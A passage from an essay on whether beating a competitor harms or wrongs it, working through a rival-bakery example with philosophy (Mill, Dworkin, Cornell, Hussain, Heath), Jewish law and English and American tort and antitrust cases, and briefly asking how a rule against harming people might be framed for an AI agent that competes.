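Anyone adding up the effects of competition also has to count the customers. Suppose Harbour used to sell £600,000 of bread a year, and all its customers now buy the same bread from the rival for 20% less. Together they save £120,000 a year. Harbour's investors lost £350,000 and its employees lost £261,000 on the lower estimate, a total of £611,000. The customers' savings would exceed that total after a little over five years, or after more than nine years on the higher estimate of employees' losses.

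This leaves out other possible gains and losses. The rival's existing customers may also pay less, and the rival may hire people who had no job before. But some customers may have to travel further for bread, and the rival may raise its prices once Harbour is gone. If the price goes back up after two years, Harbour's former customers will have saved only £240,000, much less than the others lost.

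The gains and losses also fall unevenly. If Harbour had 1,000 customers, each would save £120 a year, while each employee would lose at least £21,750. An agent that only adds up money would treat a year's savings for 182 customers as slightly more important than one baker's loss. Many people would give the baker's loss more weight, because someone who loses most of a year's pay can lose their home, while saving £120 changes very little. Under a strict rule against harm, the customers' savings would not count at all.

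### How often a strict rule would apply

If a rule against harming people also protected companies, it would apply constantly. Every dissolution would count as harming a person, and the British registry's figures for April to June 2026 average about 1,720 dissolutions a day. Company insolvencies in England and Wales are much less common, at about 62 a day in July 2026. No registry counts lost customers, but most shops must lose a few to a competitor every week.

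An agent can infer little about human loss from most firm failures and takeovers, but a rule protecting companies would make it hesitate over all of them.

It could also miss serious losses at companies that survive. Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at mass layoffs where the firm stayed in business. Five years later, the people who had lost their jobs earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected. Compared with coworkers who had kept their jobs, they earned only $1,200 a quarter less, probably because those coworkers had also fallen behind similar workers elsewhere, by about $300 a quarter.

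Whether a firm survives is therefore a poor guide to how much people lose, since a company can disappear without anyone losing money, or continue for decades after ruining hundreds of its staff. An agent trying to work out whom it might hurt would learn more from how long the firm's employees have worked there, whether they could find similar work nearby, and whether any owners or suppliers depend on the firm for most of their income or wealth.

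## The view that losing to a competitor is no wrong

Harbour's shareholders lost £200,000, and its bakers may each have lost most of a year's pay. Most people would still say that none of them has a justified complaint against the rival bakery. The third answer, based on this reaction, is that competition harms people but does not wrong them. A developer could therefore let an agent compete by forbidding it to wrong people rather than to harm them. Philosophers who agree about the bakery disagree about why losing to a competitor is no wrong, and how much such a rule would permit depends on the reason.

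### Mill on the overcrowded profession

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended a version of this view in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). The book argues that society may use force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others. Competition seems to pose a problem for this principle, because anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. Mill answered that humanity does better if people can pursue their aims without being deterred by such losses. Society therefore gives disappointed competitors no legal or moral right to be spared them, and interferes only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery.

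Mill thought society should usually leave prices alone because competition makes goods cheaper and better than official price-setting does. He did not base this view on the seller's liberty. He called trade "a social act", since anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people, and he accepted that society may in principle control it.

Scholars disagree about whether Mill thought losing competitors were unharmed, or harmed but with no right to protection. Mark Tunick (2024) holds that harm, for Mill, involves the violation of a right, so losing competitors are not harmed. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues against this reading. Mill uses the overcrowded profession to show that although only damage to others can justify interference, such damage does not always justify it. Losing competitors can illustrate this point only if they have suffered damage. Riley (2024), in *Trade,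 Piecework, and the Liberty Principle*, also counts the losers' bankruptcies and unemployment as injuries, though not as wrongs.

The second reading fits the passage better, and the choice between them affects how to write a rule for an agent. If Tunick's idea of harm is right, the rule "never harm a person" already permits fair competition, as it does under Beckers and colleagues' definition when rights set the default. But if losing competitors are harmed, the rule has to change to permit fair competition.

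Riley stresses that Mill was defending fair markets, which British workers did not have. Until 1875, employers could have workers arrested for breach of contract if they were late or spoke rudely. Between 1858 and 1875 they prosecuted about 10,000 workers a year, and magistrates convicted more than 90% of them. Someone who did badly in that labour market had much more to complain about than losing to competitors.

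### Loss without legal injury

English judges had reached a similar conclusion more than four centuries earlier. In the Gloucester Grammar School case of 1410, two schoolmasters sued a man who had opened a rival school in the town. The competition had forced them to cut their fees from as much as 40 pence a quarter for each child to 12. The court ruled against them. One of the judges, Hankford, compared them to a mill owner whose neighbour builds a second mill. The first owner loses profit but cannot sue, although he could if the neighbour stopped the water from reaching his mill.

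Lawyers call this kind of loss *damnum sine injuria*, damage without legal injury, where "injury" means the violation of a right. The owner of a car that is borrowed without permission and returned with a full tank suffers the opposite, a legal injury without damage.

In *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow & Co* (1892), the courts applied the principle even to firms that had acted together against a competitor. Shipowners in the China trade had formed an association to raise their profits. They gave a 5% rebate to merchants who used only the association's ships, and threatened to drop agents who worked for outsiders. When Mogul, which they had shut out, sent ships to collect cargo, the association sent more ships to the same port and undercut its prices. Mogul sued for its losses. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected the claim in 1888, and the Court of Appeal and then the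 House of Lords upheld his decision.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen said that no trader may damage another's business by fraud, intimidation or obstruction, but that the group had done none of these things and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". Lord Justice Fry thought the courts had no power to draw a line between fair and unfair competition. Lord Esher dissented because he thought the group had cut its prices further than any purpose of trade required, in order to interfere with Mogul's business. In the House of Lords, Lord Bramwell said that Mogul was complaining about practices it had once taken part in and wanted to join again.

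Modern competition law would forbid such an arrangement, so legislators have since tried to draw the line that Fry thought courts could not. The maxim that some losses are not legal injuries did not help them, because it gives no way to tell which losses those are.

### A liberty to compete and a claim to customers

Bowen described the case as an apparent conflict between two rights, Mogul's right to trade and the group's right to trade. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in 1913, showed that the word "right" can mean different things in such cases. Two of his definitions matter here:

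- A has a **claim** against B if B owes A a duty.
- A has a **liberty** to do something, as far as B is concerned, if A owes B no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own word for this was "privilege".)

Harbour has a liberty to sell bread in the town, and so does its rival. These liberties don't conflict, because neither gives the other bakery a duty to stay away. If Harbour had a claim to customers, the rival would owe Harbour a duty to leave them alone, and the customers might owe Harbour a duty to keep coming back. But Cornell (2020) points out in *Competition Wrongs* that nobody wrongs a seller by declining to buy. Harbour therefore keeps its liberty to sell bread even if it loses its last customer.

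Harbour does have some claims. Its rival has a duty not to burn down the bakery, and a café that has agreed to buy 50 loaves a day until December has a duty to pay for them. Hohfeld's scheme shows how these cases differ from an ordinary loss of trade, but it doesn't show that the law ought to treat them differently. If a government gave Harbour a legal monopoly on bread, Harbour would have a claim that its rival stay out of the trade, so one still needs a reason why bakers should not normally have such claims.

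### Two explanations

The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Arthur Ripstein, whom Cornell quotes at length, explain this by saying that people have to answer only for violating someone's rights. Dworkin compares us to swimmers in separate lanes, each free to swim as fast as possible although only one can win. A swimmer has to defend crossing into another lane, but not winning. Dworkin calls the loser's setback "bare competition harm" and says nobody could begin to lead a life if it were forbidden. One of his examples is a small grocer in a town where a supermarket chain decides to open.

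Ripstein reasons similarly. A mousetrap maker can lose customers to someone with a better design, a restaurant can lose business when the hotel next door closes, and a late shopper can find that the milk has run out, but all of them still control everything that belongs to them. The size of the loss makes no difference, because losing a fair contest does not put the loser under the winner's power.

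Cornell agrees that the maker of the better mousetrap wrongs nobody, but for a different reason. Cornell thinks people generally have to answer for harming others, but competition gives them a limited exemption. The idea draws on Thomas Nagel's example of a boxing match, in which each boxer should think only about winning, because the match would have no point if they helped each other. Boxing also has rules, padded gloves and a doctor who can stop the fight. Businesses similarly have good reason not to worry about each other, since nobody would build a better mousetrap if they had to worry about putting other manufacturers out of business.

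The exemption applies only while the competition serves its purpose. Cornell takes this limit from Christopher McMahon, who argued in 1981 that an efficient market may require some relaxation of the duty not to harm others. McMahon sees no economic justification for a business to cause a harm it could avoid without any loss of efficiency. Cornell concludes that a competitor is wronged when it suffers a loss because someone acted inconsistently with the social value of the competition, even if the competitor had no right to what it lost.

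A 1970s Florida case supports this. Lehigh, a property company, paid for potential buyers to visit its land. Leroy Azar, a former employee, recognised these customers in the street by their big envelopes of sales literature. He persuaded them to cancel their contracts with Lehigh and buy from him. A court held that Azar had unlawfully interfered with Lehigh's business, even though federal law gave the customers three days to cancel. Cornell thinks Azar would probably not have been liable if he had given the same advice purely as a concerned citizen. Lehigh would have lost the same customers and had the same rights, so its rights alone do not seem to explain the difference.

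A defender of Dworkin might say that businesses have a right that their competitors obey the rules. Cornell replies that this makes the market too much like a board game, whose players agree to the rules beforehand. The supposed right also doesn't explain why the US Supreme Court, in a case about printer cartridges, let Static Control sue Lexmark for misleading customers. Static Control sold parts to Lexmark's competitors but did not compete directly with Lexmark. The right covers too much as well. If a competitor's dishonest advertisement only drives away its own customers, it has broken the rules, but other businesses have nothing to complain about.

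One could narrow this to a right not to lose business through rule-breaking. Cornell thinks that this labels the wrong without explaining it. That may be too quick, because people also have a right not to be run over by careless drivers, and a careless driver who hits nobody does not violate it. Cornell could answer that a pedestrian's legs belong to her, but a shop's customers do not belong to the shop. That is a real difference, but someone who believes in rights could still hold that businesses have a right not to have their customers taken by fraud, even though they do not own them.

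### Where the explanations disagree

The two explanations agree about most of what businesses do. The table shows what each implies about some things the rival, or a hotel next door, could do to Harbour.

| Act | If only violations of rights need a defence | If harms need a defence |
|---|---|---|
| The rival sells the same bread for less | No wrong | No wrong, because competition exists partly to lower prices |
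| The rival burns down Harbour's bakery | Wrong | Wrong |
| The rival lies about what is in its own bread | Wrongs the customers, and Harbour only if it has a right of its own against such lies | Wrongs Harbour too, if it loses sales |
| The hotel closes to spite Harbour, which sold breakfasts to its guests | No wrong | Probably a wrong |
| The rival buys the last milk in town and pours it away | No wrong | Possibly a wrong |

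Ripstein and Cornell disagree most clearly about the owner who closes a hotel out of spite. On Ripstein's explanation, only ownership matters, and an owner may close a hotel for any reason or none. For Cornell, the owner is using a freedom that people have for other purposes, and may have to answer for the restaurant's losses.

The wasted milk is a harder case. Cornell admits that some readers will find it implausible that a wasteful shopper wrongs anyone, but is less sure that they are right, particularly when somebody else could have put the milk to good use. The case for a complaint is stronger with larger quantities, such as all the flour in the county. On Dworkin and Ripstein's explanation, as it stands, the other bakers have no complaint even if the buyer lets the flour rot, which seems a serious weakness.

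Cornell's view has its own difficulty, because a dishonest advertisement can cause losses to people far removed from it. If a juice company loses sales to a competitor's misleading label and cuts its staff, the dry cleaner those workers used loses business too. Cornell accepts that the dry cleaner should not be able to sue, but would limit such complaints only by asking what really caused the loss and what courts can practically handle. An agent trying to avoid wronging anybody might therefore have to consider many people.

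The agent would not have to justify every sale, however. Cornell says that a boxer need not consider whether each punch is permissible, and a shop can likewise cut its prices without calculating the benefit to society. The agent would only need to notice when its conduct fell outside the purpose of competition.

### Losses that pass through prices

Economists explain differently why Harbour's loss might not matter. They call it a pecuniary externality, which *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* (Kogelmann and Carroll, 2024) defines as a cost that reaches third parties through the price system. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Cornell quotes, gives the example of someone who opens a petrol station opposite another one and takes some of its revenue. The first owner loses what the second gains, so society is no poorer. If the newcomer had destroyed the first owner's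 pumps instead, society would have lost the pumps.

The arithmetic is easiest to see if Harbour survives. Suppose that it matches its rival's 20% price cut and keeps all the customers who used to spend £600,000 a year. If they buy the same amount of bread, Harbour receives £120,000 less each year and they pay £120,000 less:

−£120,000 + £120,000 = £0

If the lower price also leads some people to buy more bread, there is a further gain. This is why economists usually treat losses to a competitor differently from pollution, which may make the neighbours ill without making anyone else correspondingly healthier.

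But in the original example Harbour closed, and when a firm closes, the gains need not match the losses. The research on layoffs suggested that part of what displaced workers lose may not become anyone else's gain. Losses caused by price changes can also be inefficient. *Value, Externalities, and the Boundaries of the Market* (2020) argues that some of these losses are no different in kind from pollution and can exceed the gains that come with them.

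Even if gains exactly matched losses, that would not settle who may be made to bear the loss. A burglar who takes £120,000 from Harbour gains exactly what Harbour loses, and competition can have the same effect on two bank balances. The difference is that the burglar took something that belonged to Harbour. An economist could add that burglary makes people spend money on locks and guards and discourages them from earning anything worth stealing, but those effects are not Harbour's complaint against the burglar. The economic argument therefore needs an account of rights or of fair competition to establish who has been wronged.

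The sum also leaves out how unevenly the gains and losses fall. Kogelmann and Carroll report that the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson both concluded in 2022 that such losses are in some sense morally problematic, and that if governments do not regulate them, people should at least think about how what they buy and sell affects others through prices.

The competitor need not be the one who makes up the loss. Barrera (2011) argues that the effects of price changes can be so severe that the community has a duty to help. If a town's residents all buy cheaper bread from a rival bakery, the town could use taxes to pay for retraining the bakers who lost their work. This seems fairer than charging the rival, since the customers got most of the benefit.

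### Jewish law on taking a livelihood

Some traditions hold that a competitor can sometimes complain about being ruined. Levi, in *Encroaching Upon Another Person's Livelihood*, discusses a case in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, in which a man earns his living by grinding his neighbours' wheat in an alley and another resident wants to set up a mill there. Rav Huna, an early authority, says that the first miller can stop the second for interfering with his livelihood. The Talmud's conclusion is more permissive. A resident cannot stop another resident of the same alley, but can keep out a competitor from another town unless that competitor pays local taxes.

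The Talmud also requires fishermen to keep their nets well away from a fish that someone else has spotted. Commentators disagree about what makes this case special. Rashi thought the fish were already on their way to the first man's bait, so taking them was like taking them from him. The medieval scholar Ri Migash thought it was special because the second fisherman completely destroys the first one's livelihood. Many later authorities follow Ri Migash and forbid opening a business that would leave an existing one unable to earn a living. In the twentieth century, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein applied this to a man who had opened a competing synagogue in the United States and seriously damaged the livelihood of the rabbi already there.

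There are large exceptions. If customers prefer the newcomer for its better service, it may compete even if this ruins the older business, since that business could have improved its own service. Another ruling lets an outsider open a shop if the community needs one. Levi gives the example of village grocers who charge unreasonable prices. He also thinks the restrictions on where people may trade no longer apply, because it is now normal to open a business anywhere.

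The rival bakery probably would not have wronged Harbour if Harbour could have cut its own prices, but it might have if circumstances beyond Harbour's control prevented this. An AI agent whose costs no human baker could match would be a harder case. Neither Dworkin's view nor Mill's depends on whether the loser had a chance to respond. It is reasonable to care about this, because a threat to a baker's income can encourage her to bake better bread only if she can do something about the threat.

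Jewish law also recognizes conduct that is blameworthy but not a legal wrong. When a poor man is about to take a cake and somebody else snatches it, the Talmud calls the second man wicked, even though he has stolen nothing. The medieval authority Rashba similarly held that a tailor who tried to lure away another tailor's regular customer owed his rival no money but deserved a strong rebuke. Mill, too, thought that people could deserve disapproval for hurting someone without violating that person's rights, although he did not apply this to ordinary competition.

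### Institutions that set people against each other

Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, criticises the contest rather than the winner. In the main example, a physics department has two junior professors, each with a 50% chance of doing work good enough to earn a permanent post. The department then merges the two posts, so that only the one who does better can stay. Each still has a 50% chance, and the department still judges them on their work. But now every paper one of them publishes makes the other more likely to fail, and each has a powerful reason not to care about that.

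Hussain thinks that the second arrangement mistreats the professors, and that neither unfairness nor inequality explains why. Because the merged post guarantees an unequal result, he also describes two schemes in which both professors succeed 25% of the time and both fail 25% of the time. Only one scheme makes them compete, and he thinks that one is worse.

Scarce goods can be allocated without such contests. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play tennis for it. One patient will go without either way, but only the tennis match gives the two a reason to work against each other.

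Hussain objects to contests for things people need, in institutions they cannot easily leave. He does not object to ordinary games, which people can leave and which usually decide nothing important. He thinks that citizens owe each other some solidarity in obtaining basic goods, much as neighbours should help to save each other's houses from a fire. A labour market in which losing a job means losing medical care gives them strong reasons to disregard each other. One remedy is to provide such goods without a contest. Another is to limit both how much people can lose and how much they can win. People may then compete for bigger houses and better holidays.

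None of this implies that the rival wronged Harbour. Hussain's theory is about institutions and does not cover how people should behave within them. It suggests that a baker who loses both her job and her health insurance may have a complaint against the society that tied the two together, rather than against the rival.

Drissen and a co-author extend the criticism in *Putting Yourself on the Line*, arguing that such contests also take an emotional toll and use up time that people could have spent on something else. Kendall questions it in *The more the merrier*, replying to Hussain that the damage to solidarity shrinks as the number of competitors grows and almost disappears at about a hundred. That may be reassuring about a national job market, but less so about two bakeries competing on the same street.

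The philosopher Joseph Heath (2025) makes a more general objection in *Hussain on the Market*. He distinguishes a critique of capitalism from a "kvetch", a complaint about something that every workable economy would share. Even most forms of market socialism, which change who owns firms, would need firms to compete to set prices. Central planning would avoid competition, but with major drawbacks. Soviet planners, for example, had to decide how many ball bearings to make in each of more than 1,000 sizes and grades. Heath also notes that the complaint about competition does not appear in Hussain's later book.

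This is a good reply to anyone who wants an economy without rivalry, but it is less effective against Hussain, who accepts competitive markets in the 2020 article and wants only to limit what people can lose in them. Hussain points out that many European countries already have such limits and still do well economically.

Heath's discussion of a dismissed dress cutter is more useful for Harbour's case. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen described how his father lost his job in a garment factory at 69 because there was not enough work. Heath replies that people who produce things for others have to let those others decide what they want. Cohen's father had no right to go on making dresses if women wanted fewer of them, and a socialist factory would also have had to move him to other work. Similarly, if Harbour had a claim to its customers, it would have some control over what other people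 eat for breakfast.

### What competition permits and forbids

In an earlier article, *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath argued that competition permits some selfishness but also limits it. In everyday morality, people often ask how they would feel if others did the same to them. A petrol station owner who asked this before cutting prices might never cut them. Sellers in a market would all make more money if none undercut the others, so price competition is bad for them in the same way that littering is bad for passengers on a train. Society encourages price competition because buyers benefit and because everyone can tell from the resulting prices how scarce things are.

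The bakeries that divided up the town's streets to protect each other's trade would therefore be cooperating where society needs them to compete. Heath compares this restraint to that of the runners in the film *Chariots of Fire*, who have an understanding that nobody will train very hard. The most talented runner would probably win anyway, and all the runners are spared the effort, but spectators see slower races.

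Heath's test for healthy competition is whether outsiders gain more than the competitors lose. Hard training usually passes, while steroids fail because they damage athletes' health and force other athletes to take them too. Competition among Hungarian paprika makers poisoned customers in 1994, when some makers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the colour of their spice. Honest producers came under pressure to do the same, and officials eventually had to remove all the paprika in the country from the shops.

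So a business may compete on price, quality or quantity, but it may not do whatever it takes to win. Heath adds that it should not break the spirit of the rules by exploiting loopholes, or start cheating because a competitor has. He rejects David Gauthier's claim that morality is unnecessary in a perfectly competitive market, because no real market is perfectly competitive. For example, buyers often know less than sellers, and some costs fall on people who are neither buying nor selling.

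Heath also discusses the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, whose view is close to Cornell's. Applbaum thinks that the harm to a losing competitor counts against what the winner did, but that the benefits of the whole system can outweigh it. He doubts that the losers have consented to the harm. People who buy used cars, for example, may expect the dealer to deceive them without having agreed to it. Heath thinks Applbaum is broadly right, but finds the position a little tricky to defend because it treats the losers partly as a means of benefiting everyone else.

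The permission to compete covers only dealings in the market. Heath thinks managers owe employees much more restraint than firms owe their competitors, because managers have power over employees that a firm does not have over its competitors, and because a firm depends on its staff trusting it. An agent in charge of the rival bakery may try to win all of Harbour's customers, but it may not treat its own bakers as opponents.

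## When ruining or closing a firm is treated as a wrong

There are many ways to ruin a firm between selling cheaper bread and burning down a rival's bakery, and judges have disagreed about how to decide which are wrongful. Some judges look at the motive of whoever ruined the firm and others at the means used, while competition authorities mostly look at the effect on the public. The choice of test also affects whether the firm, the people behind it or its customers count as the victim.

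### A barber shop opened out of spite

Edward Tuttle was a barber in a Minnesota village. He sued Cassius Buck, a wealthy banker, for opening a second barber shop there solely to ruin him. Buck argued that anyone may open a barber shop, and that a bad motive does not make a lawful act unlawful.

In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), the Minnesota Supreme Court let Tuttle's claim go ahead. Justice Elliott wrote that luring away a competitor's customers with lower prices is generally fair, but that it is a wrong to open a business regardless of the losses, solely to drive a competitor out, and with the intention of closing it afterwards. He called describing such conduct as competition "a perversion of terms" and wrote that the conduct may be morally no better than highway robbery.

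Elliott thought that Tuttle should lose because Tuttle had not alleged that Buck was running the shop at a loss or planned to close it, and because the complaint, without its adjectives, described an everyday business transaction. Most of the judges disagreed, but they decided only that Tuttle had a case to argue, not whether Buck had done what Tuttle said.

Elliott's doubt suggests the main problem with judging by motive, which is that motive is hard to infer from conduct. A spiteful barber and an ambitious one both rent a shop, cut hair and look for customers. Running at a loss is some evidence of spite, but many honest businesses lose money in their first year.

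American courts have limited the problem by requiring what Duport's *Disinterested Malevolence as an Actionable Wrong* describes as a malicious purpose unmixed with any other. The paper credits Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes with bringing this idea into American law. Critics objected that the law should judge what people do, not why they do it. Holmes replied that motive is irrelevant to what harm someone should have foreseen, but can matter when that person tries to justify harm they did foresee.

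The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also protects competitors with mixed motives. As quoted in *Competitor's Qualified Privilege*, it lets a business deliberately draw customers away from a competitor if the business uses no improper means, does not intend to create an illegal restraint of competition, and acts at least partly to advance its own interest in competing. A baker who hates Harbour's owners but also wants to sell bread meets this last condition.

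Oddly, under Elliott's test, a banker who ruins the barber for pleasure and then leaves has committed a wrong, but one who ruins him in order to stay and charge double for haircuts may not have, because he is acting for profit. The test depends on what Buck felt towards Tuttle and takes no account of everybody else in the village who needs a haircut. It suits a dispute between two men better than one between two companies, since a grudge against Harbour is probably a grudge against somebody who owns or runs the bakery.

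### Why English law mostly ignores motive

Eleven years before Tuttle's case appeared in the law reports, English law had gone the other way in *Allen v Flood*, a dispute over jobs rather than customers. Flood and Taylor were shipwrights who had once done ironwork at another yard, and the boilermakers regarded ironwork as their own trade. According to *Important Trades Union Case*, a newspaper report from the time, Allen, a delegate of the boilermakers' union, told the manager of the Glengall Iron Company that the other men would strike unless the two were discharged. The company let them go, and they sued Allen.

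A jury found that Allen had acted maliciously, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award of damages. The House of Lords reversed that decision by six votes to three. Allen had not persuaded the company to break a contract or used unlawful means, and malice alone did not make him liable. *The Authority of Allen v. Flood*, an early commentary, says that lawyers had until then generally believed that a malicious act against someone's trade was a wrong in itself.

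English law kept one exception, for people who act together. In the House of Lords case *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), a butchers' union near Belfast was in dispute with Leathem, a butcher who employed non-members. Leathem offered to pay for his men to join, but the union wanted to punish them for not joining sooner. It pressured Andrew Munce, who bought £20 to £30 worth of meat from Leathem every week, to stop dealing with him. The jury found that the union's members had meant to injure Leathem, not to advance their own interests, and the judges held that conspiring with that aim was unlawful.

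Lord Macnaghten reasoned that a man can resist one enemy without much difficulty, but not many at once. That is doubtful if the one enemy is a rich banker and the many are village butchers. It is even more doubtful if the one enemy is a company, because a company with 10,000 staff legally counts as one person, while two sole traders count as two.

The House of Lords confirmed the general rule in *Douglas & Ors v. Hello! Ltd & Ors* (2007), a judgment on three appeals that is usually called *OBG v Allan*, after another of the appeals. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that a bad motive can create liability in American and German law, and that some writers regret its failure to do so in English law. He thought England was better off without the idea, which had caused much uncertainty elsewhere. He also doubted that adopting it would make much practical difference, since people rarely sue for conspiracies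 like the one against Leathem.

### Shooting at the ducks

English law instead looks mainly at the means used. One example is *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, from the early eighteenth century. Keeble made money by luring wild ducks to a decoy pond and catching them. His neighbour fired six guns on one occasion and four on another to scare the ducks away. The neighbour argued that he had been standing on his own land and that nobody owns wild ducks.

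Chief Justice Holt decided for Keeble and compared the pond to a school. The owner of a new school may draw pupils away from an older one, but may not shoot at them to frighten them off. Three centuries earlier, the schoolmasters of Gloucester had sued over a rival school and lost.

Holt called the shooting malicious, so the case can also support a test based on motive. Lord Hoffmann suggested that the noise may simply have been a nuisance. The means used seem to explain Holt's school example better than motive does, since a teacher who shoots at another school's pupils does wrong whether he hates its owner or only wants more pupils.

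Two other old cases fit this pattern. In 1620 a court held a man liable for driving away a quarry's customers by threatening them with violence and lawsuits. In the 1790s the master of a ship called the *Othello*, anchored off West Africa, fired a cannon at a canoe on its way to trade with a competing ship. The *Othello*'s owners would have had no case to answer if he had instead offered the traders a better price.

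From such cases Lord Hoffmann derived the modern English test. A competitor commits a tort, meaning a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, if:

- it interferes with a third party's freedom to deal with the victim;
- the interference is unlawful as against that third party; and
- it intends to cause the victim loss.

The intention need not be spiteful. The master of the *Othello* may have had nothing against the other ship and only wanted the trade for himself. He still intended the other ship to lose trade, because that was his means of getting it. Merely foreseeing the loss would not have been enough.

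By this standard, a bakery that sets out to take all of Harbour's customers may well intend Harbour's loss too. The bakery is not liable, because a low price leaves customers free to shop where they like. If its staff stood outside Harbour's door and threatened anyone who went in, they would violate the customers' rights, and Harbour could sue because the threats were meant to harm it.

Under this test, therefore, Harbour's complaint depends on a wrong to someone else. The test also excludes many unlawful acts that would cost Harbour money. Suppose the rival makes cheaper bread with an oven that infringes an inventor's patent. Harbour loses sales because of the rival's wrongdoing, but only the inventor can sue, since the infringement does not stop anyone from buying Harbour's bread.

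OBG, the company the judgment is usually named after, laid underground pipes. In 1992 its main customer withheld payment, and OBG could not pay its debts. One of its creditors appointed receivers to take control of it under a security document that turned out to secure no debt. The receivers had no right to take control, but they believed they did. OBG went into liquidation ten days later, and the trial judge found that the liquidation had been inevitable.

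The receivers admitted that they had trespassed on OBG's land and wrongfully taken its equipment, and their good faith was no defence. OBG also claimed for the value of its contracts, which made up most of the £1.85 million that the trial judge awarded. A majority of the House of Lords rejected this claim. The receivers had not induced anyone to break a contract, used unlawful means against a third party or intended to cause OBG loss. So someone who makes an honest mistake about who controls a company can be liable for entering its land and taking its equipment, but not necessarily for the collapse in the value of its business.

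### Customers who were free to leave

American courts can treat a competitor's methods as improper even if they are not otherwise unlawful. An example is *Azar v. Lehigh Corp* (1978), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal. Lehigh put its customers up at its own expense in the community's only motel, which it owned. Leroy Azar spotted them by their big envelopes, followed them to the motel, and went to their rooms. He offered to handle the cancellation of their contracts with Lehigh if they would move out and buy a plot from him.

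Azar would probably have won in England. He did not threaten or deceive the customers, and they broke no contract by using their legal right to cancel. He said they were getting comparable land for less money. If so, the court protected Lehigh at some cost to the people who would have bought from Azar.

The best argument for the decision is that Lehigh had paid for the customers' visit. If anyone could wait in the motel and take them, developers might stop inviting people, and fewer buyers would see the land. Cornell's theory supports the same result. The order against Azar was also narrow. It kept him from approaching Lehigh's guests at the motel and sales offices but did not forbid him to sell land.

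Cases like this are exceptions. *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* calls the rule that competition is not a tort one of the most firmly established principles of the common law. A more recent Restatement requires a firm that sues a competitor to prove that the competitor did more than compete.

A test based on means can also miss a serious harm to the public. In the UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Health and another v Servier Laboratories Ltd* (2021), the authorities that pay for National Health Service drugs claimed more than £200 million from the maker of a blood pressure medicine. They alleged that Servier had deceived the European Patent Office into granting a patent, which delayed cheaper versions of the drug. Servier denied this, but the judges assumed for the appeal that it was true.

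The claim still failed because the deceived parties, the patent office and the English courts, had no dealings with the NHS that the deceit could have interfered with. The first judge to hear the case had pointed out that if the NHS could sue, so could insurers, foreign health services and every maker of a cheaper version. He thought any remedy should come from competition law, under which the NHS was bringing a separate claim.

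### Competition, not competitors

Ong (2011) notes in *Competition Law and the Common Law of Unfair Competition* that some conduct is lawful under competition law or the torts of unfair competition but not under both. The test in tort is whether one business has wronged another, while the test in competition law (called antitrust law in the US) is whether a business has damaged the process that keeps prices down and quality up. Competition law also forbids price-fixing, whether by people or AI agents.

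Lawyers say that competition law protects competition, not competitors. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Brunswick v Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick made bowling equipment and had taken over bowling alleys that could not pay for it. The owners of some nearby alleys sued, arguing that without Brunswick the failing alleys would have closed and their own alleys would have gained the customers. A jury awarded them more than $2 million, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because their loss came from increased competition, and antitrust law is not meant to prevent that kind of loss.

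The slogan goes back to the Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision, and it has not always meant that small firms must look after themselves. In that case the Court blocked a merger partly to keep small, locally owned shops in business, and accepted that this might sometimes mean higher prices.

Price cuts are the hardest case, because they are what competition is supposed to produce. In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost until its competitors close, and then raises its prices. The American test comes from *Brooke Group v Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes. It said that Brown & Williamson, a larger company, had sold its own version at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices. The US Supreme Court required two things of anyone who makes such a claim:

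1. The competitor's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs.
2. The competitor had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses later through higher prices. (Under the main American law against monopolies, this must be a "dangerous probability".)

Liggett lost on the second point. Brown & Williamson had only about an eighth of the market, so it could not have raised prices much unless the other big cigarette companies had raised theirs too. The Court said that a target's painful losses are "of no moment to the antitrust laws if competition is not injured". It also said that pure malice towards a competitor is not enough on its own, so a claim like Tuttle's would have to rest on a different law.

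Suppose that a loaf costs Harbour's rival £1.00 to make, including a normal return for its owner, so that £1.00 is also the competitive price. The rival sells loaves for 70p, and has sold 500,000 of them by the time Harbour closes. Its loss is:

500,000 × (£1.00 − £0.70) = £150,000

This satisfies the first part of the test. The rival now has the town to itself and charges £1.40, which is 40p above the competitive price. To recover its losses it must sell:

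£150,000 ÷ £0.40 = 375,000 loaves

If the town buys 500,000 loaves a year at £1.00 but a quarter fewer at £1.40, the rival will take exactly a year to recover its losses. If the owner could have earned 10% on the money elsewhere, the rival has to recover £165,000, which takes about 13 months.

A high price attracts new bakeries, and one of them might buy Harbour's ovens cheaply from the liquidator before the rival has recovered its losses. If that bakery opens after six months and brings the price back to £1.00, the rival will have recovered only £75,000. If this was always likely to happen, Harbour has no claim under *Brooke Group*, even though it has closed.

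Doing the same sums for the customers shows the reason for this rule. They saved about £150,000 while bread cost 70p, then overpaid by £150,000 on the first 375,000 loaves at £1.40. They therefore start to lose overall at about the point where the rival starts to gain, or slightly sooner, because some people will have gone without bread. If the rival never recovers its losses, its owner has paid for the customers' cheap bread. The calculation leaves out the £350,000 that Harbour's investors lost and the wages that its bakers lost.

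Harbour itself can still sue. Each customer has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so American law relies on ruined competitors to enforce the rule and awards them three times their losses. Very few have won such cases since 1993. Some economists think the test is too strict, because a chain that ruins one bakery may frighten off competitors in ten other towns and make its money back there.

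### The European approach

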